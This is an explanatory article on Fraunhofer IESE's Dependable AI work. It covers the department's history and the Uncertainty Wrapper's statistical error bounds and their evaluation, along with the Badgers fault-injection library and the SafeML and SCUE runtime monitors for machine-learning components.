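# Dependable AI at Fraunhofer IESE: the department, its methods and its industrial projects

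## The department, its people and the problem it works on

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), an applied research institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, uses the name "Dependable AI" for its work on AI systems whose failures could do serious harm. *Dependable AI*, a Fraunhofer IESE web page for prospective customers, defines the term as controlling the risk of unacceptable failures and functional insufficiencies of AI systems. Typical systems are automated vehicles, robots that share a workspace with people, and software that interprets medical images. The institute's Data Science department is mainly responsible for this work, which it shares with the Safety Engineering department.

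### A component that nobody can fully specify

Software in a car can assign each camera image of a traffic sign to one of a few dozen classes, such as stop, give way or speed limit 50. Nobody can write rules that cover every sign at every distance, in every light and behind every kind of dirt or snow. Developers therefore collect labelled images and let a learning algorithm generalise from them. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, calls such software a data-driven component. Its behaviour comes from a data sample instead of the code or models in which engineers define a conventional component's behaviour.

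The classifier's only specification is its collection of examples, so the requirements for cases outside that collection remain implicit. Every driver knows how the car should interpret a stop sign half covered in snow, but no document lists the case. Inspecting the finished model does not help much either, because the internal structure of a neural network rarely follows human intuition. For these reasons, Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on uncertainty assessment, states that a data-driven component cannot be guaranteed to behave as intended in all cases.

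Testing can reduce uncertainty about the classifier's error rate but cannot eliminate it. Suppose the classifier reads 3,000 randomly drawn test images without a mistake. The strongest claim this supports at 95% confidence is that its true error rate p is below about 0.001, the solution of (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05. At a rate of one error in a thousand, a driver who passes a hundred signs a day could meet a misreading every ten days. Further training does not remove the problem. Kläs divides the error on unseen data into bias, variance and an irreducible part. More training data can lower the variance, and a more complex model can lower the bias while raising the variance, but the irreducible part does not depend on the model.

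The classifier's output also does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. In *Engineering of Industrial AI Solutions*, a talk at a Berlin business school, Heidrich (2022) showed a model that reported "no stop sign" with a confidence of 0.9999, next to separate uncertainty values of 0.02 and 0.40. The slide is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows that the institute's researchers want a figure for the chance of error that a car could act on, which the model's own confidence score does not provide.

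### What "dependable" means

The term "dependability" comes from research on fault-tolerant computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and two colleagues, gives two definitions. It grew out of committee work begun in 1980. The original definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative adds the criterion that a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. IESE uses a short form of this second definition and credits it to Jean-Claude Laprie.

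Dependability in this sense covers several properties, and the traffic-sign classifier needs most of them. It should be ready when the car starts (availability) and keep working correctly throughout the journey (reliability). It should not contribute to a catastrophe (safety), nobody should be able to tamper with it (integrity), and engineers should be able to update it when the signs change (maintainability).

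A dependable system may fail, but not too often or too badly, and somebody has to set that limit. IESE names two principles that it regards as widely accepted. Under a positive risk balance, the automated system must endanger life and limb less than a human operator would. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the manufacturer must show that it has taken every reasonable measure to reduce the risk. The institute adds that ethics committees, among others, are still debating exactly what counts as acceptable.

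The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues predates modern deep learning, but its distinction between two kinds of service failure fits the classifier well. A service can depart from its specification, or the specification can describe the system's function inadequately. The specification of a data-driven component is always inadequate in this sense, because it consists of examples. The taxonomy also separates an error, a wrong state inside the system, from a failure, which reaches the outside. If the classifier misses a stop sign, the car contains an error, which becomes a failure only if the car drives on. A map, a second sensor or the driver may prevent that. IESE's best-known method, the Uncertainty Wrapper, addresses the stage between error and failure by attaching to each output an upper bound on its probability of being wrong.

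Functional safety is a narrower idea than dependability. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines it as the part of a system's safety that depends on its components responding correctly to their inputs. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, quoted in imbus' *functional safety*, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. That definition easily covers a camera with a short circuit, but it fits poorly when a classifier runs exactly as built and misreads a faded sign, because nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortcomings of the intended function, which is why IESE's definition of Dependable AI mentions functional insufficiencies as well as failures. On its undated page *Automotive & Mobility*, Fraunhofer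 IESE judges that both standards still give too little support for assuring highly interconnected vehicle systems, and it singles out machine learning as a challenge.

A claim of dependability holds only for a particular set of conditions. Kläs calls this set the application scope and defines it as a possibly infinite set of entities or events with common properties, or a population in statistical terms. It is limited in time, space and subject matter. Kläs gives the example of all valid traffic signs erected in Germany as passenger cars perceive them in 2016. If the test images represent that population, developers can state an error rate for it with a known level of confidence. That error rate no longer applies if the cars drive in the United States, even if the tests were good.

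Some departures from the scope are easy to detect. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs suggest comparing the vehicle's GPS position with the boundaries of the intended area. Changes over time are harder to detect. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a classifier with flawless results on the signs of 2016 would have been partly out of date a year later, even if it was used only in Germany. Kläs considers such drift unavoidable in the long run for most data-driven models, because every test set consists of past data.

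### An institute that lives on contracts

IESE belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a non-profit research organisation founded in 1949. As of April 2026, Fraunhofer had 74 institutes and independent research units, more than 30,000 employees and an annual budget of €3.6 billion. IESE has about 250 employees, according to a copy of its own job advertisement on ZipRecruiter (*Take the Initiative*, 2026). Peter Liggesmeyer is executive director, and Jörg Dörr joined the management as scientific director in November 2025.

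The funding model explains much of what the institute produces. According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, federal and state governments provide no more than a third of the budget as base funding, and the institutes have to compete for the rest. In 2025, external sources supplied 71.1% of the operating budget for contract research: 31.0% came from industry, 30.1% from German federal and state project funding, and the remainder from other sources, such as the EU. These figures are for Fraunhofer as a whole, and the mix at IESE may differ. Fraunhofer considers the "pressure to acquire contracts" healthy because it encourages entrepreneurial thinking.

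Under that pressure, IESE needs results that companies can use. Alongside its papers, it offers methods for building and assessing AI systems, software that customers can add to their own models, seminars with certificates, and joint projects. The Uncertainty Wrapper has taken most of these forms. The German research ministry paid for part of Kläs's 2018 overview through the collaborative project CrESt. A year later, Kläs and Sembach published the wrapper's concept and mathematics, with traffic-sign recognition as the example. The institute then applied the method to an existing AI component of IAV, an automotive engineering company. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* presents this transfer project as a customer reference.

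The same arrangement is a reason to read the institute's publications with some care. Its web pages are partly advertising, and customers don't have to release their results. The institute's exhibitor profile at Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, mentions well over 2,000 customer projects in almost 30 years. That total covers all of IESE's work, from farming software to digital services for towns, so it doesn't show how many projects involved AI.

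### The name and the place of the department

No department at IESE has the name Dependable AI. The institute's structure page, as it stood in November 2026, lists three divisions: Embedded Systems, Dependable Systems, and Digital Innovation & Smart City. Fraunhofer IESE divides Dependable Systems into four departments:

| Department | Task |
|---|---|
| Data Science | AI innovation and the safety assurance of AI systems |
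| Safety Engineering | functional and operational safety |
| Security Engineering | cyber security and data sovereignty |
| Digital Health Engineering | digital transformation in healthcare |

Dependable AI at Fraunhofer IESE is a theme that draws mainly on the data science and safety engineering departments. On its automotive page, the institute calls the term a "buzzword" for a framework that makes the uncertainties of machine learning controllable. Fraunhofer IPA, a sister institute for manufacturing and automation, has its own group under the same heading that works on similar questions of explanation, verification and uncertainty, so the two are easily confused.

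The label and the department's place in the institute have both changed. In its annual report for 2018, Fraunhofer IESE used the label "SafeAI" and promised to make AI possible in safety-critical environments. In July of that year Andreas Jedlitschka, who now runs Data Science, headed a Data Engineering department, according to Fraunhofer's *Data Scientists* (2018). This was probably the same unit under an earlier name. By March 2020 the department was called Data Science and belonged to the Smart Digital Solutions division under Jens Heidrich. The only other department listed in the division's flyer, Fraunhofer IESE's *Smart Digital Solutions* (2020), built digital platforms for villages and cities.

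Heidrich still managed the division in June 2022, when he gave the Berlin talk with "Dependable AI" printed on every slide. He left the post in September 2023 and became a professor in Mainz the following month. In a 2024 interview for the institute's magazine, *Verlässlichkeit von Systemen* ("Dependability of Systems"), Daniel Schneider appeared as manager of the Dependable Systems division and spoke of "our Uncertainty Wrapper". The Data Science department therefore probably changed divisions between mid-2022 and 2024. Schneider did not discuss a reorganisation.

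The research predates the move. The 2020 flyer describes assuring qualities such as dependability and trustworthiness as a special focus of the department, and advertises procedures and software for assessing all the uncertainties of an AI-based decision. The move put the data scientists in the same division as the safety engineers, whose methods they need to use an error estimate as evidence that a car is safe.

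### Who does the work

Jedlitschka still headed Data Science in March 2026, when Fraunhofer IESE's *Dr. Andreas Jedlitschka* described the department as responsible for every stage of a data-driven solution, from finding a use for the data to judging the benefit. Schneider still led the division in November 2026.

Michael Kläs largely began the work on uncertainty. In 2018, Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer proposed sorting the uncertainty of a data-driven component by source: the limits of the model, the quality of the input, and use outside the application scope. Most of the institute's later work on the subject keeps this division. Kläs has also written about how the subject entered standards in *DIN SPEC 92005*, a Fraunhofer IESE post on a German specification for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning. The specification has been public since January 2024, and IESE provided the deputy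 chairman for its development.

A small group of researchers developed the wrapper method and carried out most of its published tests. Lisa Jöckel, Kläs's most frequent co-author, published a framework for building wrappers with him in 2020 and a comparison with deep ensembles in 2021. Deep ensembles train several networks and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Pascal Gerber presented the 2022 study on decision trees at a workshop that March. Janek Groß worked with all three on *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), which again deals with traffic signs. All four are also listed with an IESE affiliation on a study comparing the wrapper with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of candidate answers instead of a single one.

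Julien Siebert, a Senior AI Expert in the department as of November 2026, works on data quality and generative AI. The recent posts on Siebert's Fraunhofer IESE author page cover coding assistants that plan and edit software on their own, and the use of one language model to grade another's output. It is less clear what counts as a wrong output for these systems than for a classifier with a few dozen possible answers.

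Jan Reich has led the Safety Engineering department since 2024, according to Fraunhofer IESE's profile *Jan Reich*, current in July 2026. Before that, Reich coordinated the framework for the safety argument in VVM, a German research project on the verification and validation of automated driving. The project examined how a manufacturer can justify the approval of a highly automated vehicle. A bound on how often the car misreads a sign can serve as one piece of evidence in such a justification.

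## How the Uncertainty Wrapper estimates the chance of error

An overall error rate is a poor estimate of the chance of error on a single image. A classifier that misreads 8% of all traffic signs may misread almost none on a clear day and a third of them in heavy rain. The Uncertainty Wrapper therefore adjusts its upper bound on the chance of error to the conditions in which the car took the image.

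The method uses Kläs and Vollmer's three sources of uncertainty, which form the layers of an "onion shell". The core is model fit, the error that remains under good conditions. The next layer, input quality, is the additional error due to rain, backlight or a dirty lens. Kläs measures it as the difference between the error that testers observe in a given situation and the error that model fit explains. The outer layer, scope compliance, covers use outside the application scope. Ordinary testing is enough to measure model fit, but input quality and scope compliance change from moment to moment, so the wrapper has to assess them while the car is driving.

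### Sorting situations with a decision tree

The wrapper treats the classifier as a black box, so developers can add it without changing the existing model. A chapter in *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, edited by Böhm, Broy and colleagues (2021), describes the wrapper's parts, using traffic sign recognition as the example. A "quality model" first turns raw readings into quality factors, such as the level of precipitation, which can come from a rain sensor. A decision tree, the "quality impact model", then sorts the situation by these factors. It might check whether rain exceeds 2 mm per hour, then whether the image is blurred, until the case reaches a leaf such as "dry and sharp". The learning algorithm selects these checks so that cases in the same leaf have similar error rates. An engineer can read the path to a leaf to see why the wrapper reports a high uncertainty.

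Kläs argues for keeping this estimate outside the classifier because a learning algorithm tends to discard information that does not help it decide which sign an image shows. Some of that information, such as the image's low resolution, is valuable for predicting whether the answer will be wrong.

The tree needs two sets of labelled cases. The first set determines its questions and can contain far more fog and rain than real traffic, so that the algorithm has enough examples of each. The second set, the calibration data, supplies the error rates and has to match the application scope. Photographs of signs in rare conditions are scarce, so IESE's researchers often add artificial rain, dirt or blur to real images.

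### From an error count to an upper bound

Suppose n calibration cases arrive at a leaf and the classifier gets k of them wrong. The ratio k/n estimates the leaf's error rate, but it may be too low by luck. The wrapper therefore reports an upper bound q at a chosen confidence level 1 − α. In the standard one-sided binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, q is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only α:

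Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i) = α

Scholz (2007) calls this bound exact because its minimum probability of covering the true rate equals the chosen confidence level. Without any errors, the equation shrinks to (1 − q)^n = α. A leaf with 1,000 error-free cases then has, at 99.9% confidence, a bound of

q = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069

Ten errors in the same 1,000 cases would raise q to about 0.024, although the observed error rate is only 0.01. Lowering q to about 0.0007 requires 10,000 cases without an error in the leaf. Each tenfold reduction in q requires about ten times as much data, which has to be collected separately for each leaf.

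The bound describes the average case in a leaf. If 5% of the signs in the "dry and sharp" leaf are faded, and the classifier misreads 10% of faded signs and 0.5% of the others, the leaf's error rate is about 1%, far below the rate for faded signs. If the share of faded signs grows to 20%, the leaf's error rate rises to 2.4% and the old bound may no longer hold. A rainier year does less harm, because the tree sends the additional wet images to the leaves for rain. The wrapper can therefore handle changes in the factors its tree tests, but other changes require new calibration data.

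The confidence level also applies to one leaf at a time. A tree that asks up to eight questions in a row can have 256 leaves. If each leaf's bound has a 0.1% chance of being too low, and these chances are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the 256 bounds is too low. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence that all the bounds hold can divide the 0.1% among the leaves. For a leaf with 1,000 error-free cases, this raises q from 0.0069 to 0.0124.

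### Adding the chance of being out of scope

All of this assumes the car is within the application scope. A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability s that it is not. Besides checking the GPS position, it can measure how far recent inputs have moved from the training data, the way SafeML and the SCUE algorithm in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) do.

No sample can represent everything outside the scope. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, therefore assume the worst case, in which the classifier is always wrong there. The combined bound follows from splitting the probability of a correct output into two parts:

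P(correct) = P(correct | in scope) · P(in scope) + P(correct | out of scope) · P(out of scope)

The first part is at least (1 − q)(1 − s), and the worst-case assumption sets the second part to zero. The uncertainty u, the probability that the output is wrong, therefore satisfies

u ≤ 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)

With q = 0.0069 and s = 0.01, the bound is about 0.017, and more than half of it comes from s. Even 10,000 error-free cases in the leaf would lower it only to 0.011. The confidence level of q applies to u only if s is reliable too, and s is harder to test because the relevant cases are ones nobody planned for.

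The conference poster *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, by Kläs and Jöckel, gives the example of a classifier that reports "speed limit 50" in three situations. With 99.99% confidence, the uncertainty is below 0.2% in dry weather in Germany and at most 1.7% in rain of 7 mm per hour at the same place. At coordinates in New York, the upper limit on the uncertainty is 100%, so the output is worthless there. Establishing a limit of 0.2% at this confidence level requires at least 4,600 error-free calibration cases.

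### Scoring the estimates

Nobody can check a single statement such as "1.7% uncertainty", because the output is either right or wrong. Over many cases, the Brier score measures the mean squared distance between the stated uncertainty u_i and the result e_i, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one:

bs = (1/N) · Σ (u_i − e_i)²

Lower scores are better. If the cases fall into groups with the same stated uncertainty, such as the leaves of a tree, the score splits into three parts:

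bs = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance is ē(1 − ē), where ē is the overall error rate, so it depends only on the classifier. Resolution measures how far the groups' error rates are from the overall rate. Unreliability is the mean squared gap between stated and observed error rates.

Suppose 80% of images are dry with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are wet with a rate of 30%. The overall rate is 10%, which gives a variance of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.01. If the wrapper estimates the two rates at 6% and 35%, unreliability adds only 0.0006, and the Brier score is 0.0806. Most of that score is variation that the two groups don't explain (variance minus resolution), which IESE calls "unspecificity". IESE also reports overconfidence, the portion of unreliability that arises where the estimated uncertainty is too low, because this is the dangerous portion for a safety function.

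Each step of the wrapper affects a different part of the score. According to Kläs and Jöckel, scope checks reduce variance, grouping cases in a tree increases resolution, and calibration improves reliability. The confidence limit makes overconfidence less likely.

### Tests on pedestrians, traffic signs and blood cells

A decision tree's estimate can change sharply at a threshold. If one of the tree's questions is whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the estimate can jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs tested five smoother alternatives. They drove a simulated car through a town in the open-source simulator CARLA, and used ten years of German weather records to set realistic conditions for calibration and evaluation. YOLOv3, an object detector already several years old,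 looked for pedestrians within 25 metres. The researchers used about 1.2 million cases for training, 400,000 for calibration at 99.99% confidence and 400,000 for evaluation.

All five alternatives smoothed the jumps, but only the random forest, which averages many trees, improved the Brier score, with 0.119 against 0.122 for the single tree. Two methods based on fuzzy logic scored about 0.14, and two "soft" tree methods, which send each case down several branches with different weights, scored about 0.16. The single tree had by far the lowest unreliability, at 0.0007 against 0.113 for the random forest, and almost no overconfidence.

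That last contrast is probably exaggerated. A smooth method gives nearly every case its own estimate, so most groups contain a single case, and their observed error rate is either 0 or 1. Almost the whole Brier score then counts as unreliability, however good the estimates are. The soft trees, for example, have a Brier score of 0.16239 and an unreliability of 0.16238. Total Brier scores are safer to compare, and on these the single tree came close to the best method while being the fastest and the easiest to read.

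A car's camera captures the same sign many times as the car approaches, but the original wrapper does not use this repetition. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß and colleagues took a majority vote of the classifier's outputs over up to ten consecutive images. They added nine data quality deficits, such as haze, darkness and a steamed-up lens, to 1,307 image series from a German traffic-sign benchmark, in combinations based on weather and street data. The classifier misclassified 7.89% of single images. Majority voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% at the tenth image.

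Estimating the uncertainty of the vote is harder. The new wrapper gives its tree four additional factors: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the agreeing images. It doesn't multiply the uncertainties of the individual images, because that would be correct if the errors were independent, and dirt on a sign affects every image of it. Taking the lowest uncertainty would favour estimates that are too low by chance, and taking the highest would be overcautious.

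| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0651 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, original wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Vote, product of uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
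| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Two of the four factors, the share of agreeing images and the summed certainty, were enough to reach the best score. The new wrapper gave its lowest bound, an uncertainty of 0.0072 at 99.9% confidence, for 65.9% of the test cases. The original wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases.

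The stated confidence of 99.9% is probably too high, because the binomial bound treats calibration cases as independent. The researchers required at least 200 cases per leaf, but the calibration images came from only 392 series, each reused in 28 weather settings with ten images per setting. If the predictions for all images in a series were right or wrong together, even 392 error-free series could not support a bound below 0.017. The real dependence is weaker because the settings differ.

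The same problem was more visible in medicine. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to flow cytometry, in which lasers illuminate blood cells one by one and the light signals reveal the cell type. Experts usually draw the boundaries between cell types by hand. The researchers had samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events per sample, and trained small neural networks to recognise lymphocytes and three of their subtypes. They used 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration at 99% confidence and 34 for testing.

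For this task, the researchers derived new quality factors from the blood sample as a whole, such as how densely events cluster around the one in question. How much these factors helped depended on how good the network already was. For natural killer cells, the most difficult type, the Brier score fell from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B and T cells, the light intensities alone were enough.

The wrapper also turned the uncertainties for single events into a range for the count of each cell type. The lower limit is the sum of the certainties of the events that the network assigns to that type. The upper limit is the number of those events plus the summed uncertainties of all other events. If the network labels 600 of 1,000 events as lymphocytes with 1% uncertainty each, and the other 400 have 2% uncertainty each, the range is 594 to 608.

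Most ranges contained the count from the manual labels, and wide ranges helped identify samples worth checking. In one such sample, the network was right and the hand-drawn boundary was wrong. In another, the network had made a mistake, and the range was still too narrow to include the true count. Jöckel and colleagues suspect the range was too narrow partly because the calibration events were not independent. The 2.3 million events came from only 33 people, and the researchers consider it nearly impossible in practice to collect independent ones.

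The traffic-sign and blood-cell studies left out the scope model because all test cases came from within the scope, so their results support q but do not test s.

### Confidence scores and conformal prediction

A network's own confidence score can be high even for an input unlike anything in its training data. *Determining uncertainty, part 1*, an article from the sister institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a model trained only on dogs and domestic cats, which will probably label a jaguar a domestic cat with very high confidence. Recalibrating the scores on new data helps, but they still cannot reflect a rain sensor's reading or a GPS position.

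A network's own scores work well for some purposes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods in *probly* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The scores of a single ordinary network were highly competitive when the model could refuse the images it was least sure about, but deep ensembles and several other methods were clearly better at spotting images from outside the training distribution. A developer who only wants to discard the most doubtful outputs may therefore not need a wrapper. There is a stronger case for one if the system needs a justified estimate of its chance of error or has to detect that it is operating outside its scope.

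Conformal prediction also offers a statistical guarantee. It produces a set of candidate answers, such as "speed limit 50 or 80", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In a common version, developers use calibration data to measure how well the correct class fits the model's scores. For a probability of 95%, they choose a threshold that about 95% of those cases meet. The set for a new image contains every class that meets this threshold, so it is larger when the model is less certain.

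The coverage is an average over all images, so the sets can miss the right answer for more than 5% of foggy images if they miss it for a smaller share of clear ones. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a single small calibration set can give coverage well below the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this second problem. The wrapper handles both problems more directly by calculating a rate for each leaf and widening the bound when a leaf has few cases. Both methods depend on calibration data that resemble the data encountered in later use.

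Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared the two methods and a conventional estimate from inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainties for single answers, but this is a weak test of conformal prediction, which, as the researchers acknowledge, was not designed for that task. Their more useful result is that a combination of both methods did best at adapting the size of prediction sets to the situation and keeping coverage steady across conditions. The wrapper's single figure is easier to use for a car that must choose one speed, while a doctor can often work with a short list of possible diagnoses.

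### Later work and language models

IESE's more recent work on uncertainty includes a 30-month standardisation project, described on its web page *UncertAInty*. Partners from industry, research and standards bodies are contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification on quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. IESE's service page illustrates the wrapper with traffic signs, pedestrians and blood cells, the same three applications as in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

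The wrapper first needs a clear definition of a wrong output, which would be difficult to give for language models. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, distinguishes several targets that an estimate might predict. For instance, an answer can be correct without being faithful to the document it is supposed to summarise, and a vague question may have several good answers.

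Many existing methods are also poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tests a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. On one set of questions, SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers agree, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time, but its stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 29 percentage points on average. Counting errors in groups of similar cases, as the wrapper does, could correct such a gap for a narrow task with checkable answers, such as reading dates from invoices. For open-ended requests, collecting a representative sample and labelling each answer as right or wrong are much harder.

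## Testing data, monitoring inputs and explaining models

The Uncertainty Wrapper estimates how often a finished model is wrong, but a project has to examine its data before that. Data quality deficits can arise before training, for example when a sensor is badly adjusted or somebody mislabels an image, or later, while the system is running. IESE has tools for both stages.

### Adding faults on purpose

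Developers can use theory to predict how much a particular deficit in the data will harm the results for only a few types of model. For all others, they have to run tests. *Badgers* (Siebert, Seifert and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source Python library for such tests. The library damages good data in a controlled way, a technique known as fault injection, whereas most existing tools find outliers or fill in missing values.

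| Deficit | Meaning | How Badgers creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | random error in the values | adds random numbers, scaled to the spread of each column |
| Drift | statistical properties change over time | shifts each column, or each class of cases, by a random amount |
| Imbalance | some kinds of case are too common or too rare compared with reality | redraws the cases in chosen proportions |
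| Outliers | cases far from the rest | creates cases more than three standard deviations from the mean, or in regions with few cases |
| Typos | misspelt words | swaps neighbouring letters inside a word |

In a test, the developer first measures the model's error rate on clean data, then adds one deficit at a known strength, runs the model again and compares the error rates. The developer can also retrain the model on the damaged data to see whether it can learn to cope with the deficit.

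Suppose a sensor on a production line reads 10 on average for sound parts and 14 for faulty ones. Within each group, the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the parts are faulty. A classifier that rejects every part with a reading above 12 is wrong for 2.3% of them. All readings together have a standard deviation of about 2.24. Adding noise with a tenth of that standard deviation raises the error rate to only 2.5%, but a quarter raises it to 4.0% and half to 9.1%. Retraining does not help because 12 is still the best threshold, so the factory needs a better sensor.

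Drift has a different remedy, which is to retrain the classifier on the shifted readings. If the sensor starts to read one unit too high and the threshold stays the same, the error rate rises to 8.0%, almost entirely because the classifier rejects sound parts. Retraining moves the threshold to 13 and brings the error rate back to 2.3%.

Developers can also chain several deficits, and the order matters. In one example, Siebert and colleagues first change the proportions of four classes and then add noise. Changing the proportions draws some cases more than once, and the noise then makes these copies differ. If the noise came first, the data would contain exact duplicates.

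The paper explains the library but reports no measured loss for a real model. According to Siebert and colleagues, IESE has used Badgers in internal projects to test robustness and to enlarge training data. The PyPI page for *Badgers* 0.1.1 still describes the library as being at an early stage. The University of Helsinki's dpEmu is a similar tool that also runs the model at different error strengths and plots the results, which Badgers users have to program themselves. *Jenga* presents another library for testing models against errors common in production.

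Artificial faults are useful only if they resemble real ones, and real faults rarely occur alone. According to a Fraunhofer IESE flyer, the dirty parts of a traffic sign reflect less of a car's headlights in the dark. The Data Science department has therefore built separate software for traffic-sign images that accounts for such interactions. Adding dirt and darkness independently would leave the dirty parts too bright, and the test could underestimate the loss.

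### Comparing incoming data with the design data

Fault injection covers only the deficits that developers think of. IESE developed SafeML with outside partners to detect other changes while the system is running. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes SafeML's two phases. During design, engineers record how each feature's values are distributed in the data used to build the model. At runtime, SafeML collects a window of recent inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the recorded one. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can ignore the model's output or switch to a safer mode, such as driving more slowly.

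SafeML can use several distance measures. One of the simplest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let F(x) be the share of values that are at most x. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_design(x) − F_window(x)|

If 30% of the design images have a brightness of 80 or less, but 75% of the images in the window do, D is at least 0.45. D reaches its maximum of 1 once the two sets of values no longer overlap, so it stays the same if they move further apart. The Wasserstein distance keeps increasing, because it measures how far the values have moved on average. If every image becomes 20 units darker, the Wasserstein distance is 20.

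The engineers have to choose a window size and a threshold, and both choices involve trade-offs. Even when nothing in the world has changed, a small window differs from the design data by chance. For a window of n independent values and a much larger design set, the standard statistical threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.19 for 50 images and 0.10 for 200. At that rate, a system that checks 1,000 windows a day would raise about 50 false alarms. Lowering the rate to 1% cuts this to about ten but raises the threshold for 50 images to 0.23, so the monitor misses more small shifts.

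A larger window makes small shifts detectable, but it takes longer to fill, and a car may have driven through a patch of fog before the alarm. A short disturbance can also go undetected among normal images. If 10 of 50 images are abnormal and the other 40 match the design data perfectly, D cannot exceed 0.2, which is barely above the 5% threshold. One abnormal image adds at most 0.02. SafeML therefore suits lasting changes such as fog or a dirty lens better than a single strange sign. Consecutive camera images are not independent, so the real false-alarm rate will be higher than the formula predicts. Al-Harith, Schneider and four colleagues studied how to derive both settings in 2022.

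For its demonstration, Fraunhofer IESE used the German traffic-sign benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The researchers compared the training images with ordinary test images and with images to which they had added noise, blur, snow or fog. On every distance measure, the altered images were further from the training images than the ordinary test images were. A second demonstration used photographs of people and YOLOv8, a more recent object detector, and had the same result. IESE concludes that this validates the principle. However, the charts show average distances, not the rates of false alarms and missed shifts that an engineer would need to set a threshold.

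### Turning a distance into an error estimate

A distance of 0.3 does not tell a car how much to trust its classifier. The Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE) translates the distance into an expected error rate. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) goes through the steps for traffic signs:

1. The researchers drew half of the benchmark's images at random. They applied one kind of damage, such as blur, to the first 75% and another, such as fog, to the last 75%, so that the middle half had both.
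2. They formed 1,500 batches of 50 images, on which the classifier performed increasingly badly.
3. For each batch, they measured the classifier's error rate and the distance from the training data. They calculated the distance from values in the network's second-to-last layer, which they condensed to the few components that explain at least 85% of the variation.
4. They fitted a curve of the form u = a + b·d + c·d², where d is the distance and u the error rate.

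At runtime, the monitor only has to calculate d for the latest batch and read u from the curve. Unlike the Uncertainty Wrapper, this version of SCUE needs access to the network's internals.

The researchers then tried the curves on unfamiliar data. For the sign classifier they used photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. For a person detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, they used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They published ten batches for each:

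| Data | Relation to the scope | Mean SCUE | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | inside | 0.02 | 0.000–0.112 |
| House numbers | outside | 0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| COCO photographs | inside | 0.06 | 0.012–0.152 |
| Cityscapes street scenes | outside | 0.44 | 0.434–0.466 |

Any threshold between 0.16 and 0.43 would have sorted all 40 batches correctly, but each set had only ten batches. Even if a threshold fixed in advance sorted all ten correctly, the true rate of missed shifts could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

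It is also unclear whether the values are accurate as error rates. A classifier trained only on traffic signs gets every house number wrong, so the estimate of 0.94 is close to the correct value of 1. In street scenes, however, the detector may well find the people, so the value of 0.44 is correct only if it fails in about 44% of cases. IESE does not report how often it failed. The curve was fitted to artificially damaged images, and the same distance may not mean the same error rate for undamaged photographs of a different kind.

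For the same reason, engineers should be careful about using SCUE as the scope probability s in the wrapper's combined bound. SCUE predicts errors from any cause that increases the distance, including fog and blur. The wrapper's decision tree already accounts for fog and blur, so the bound would count some errors twice.

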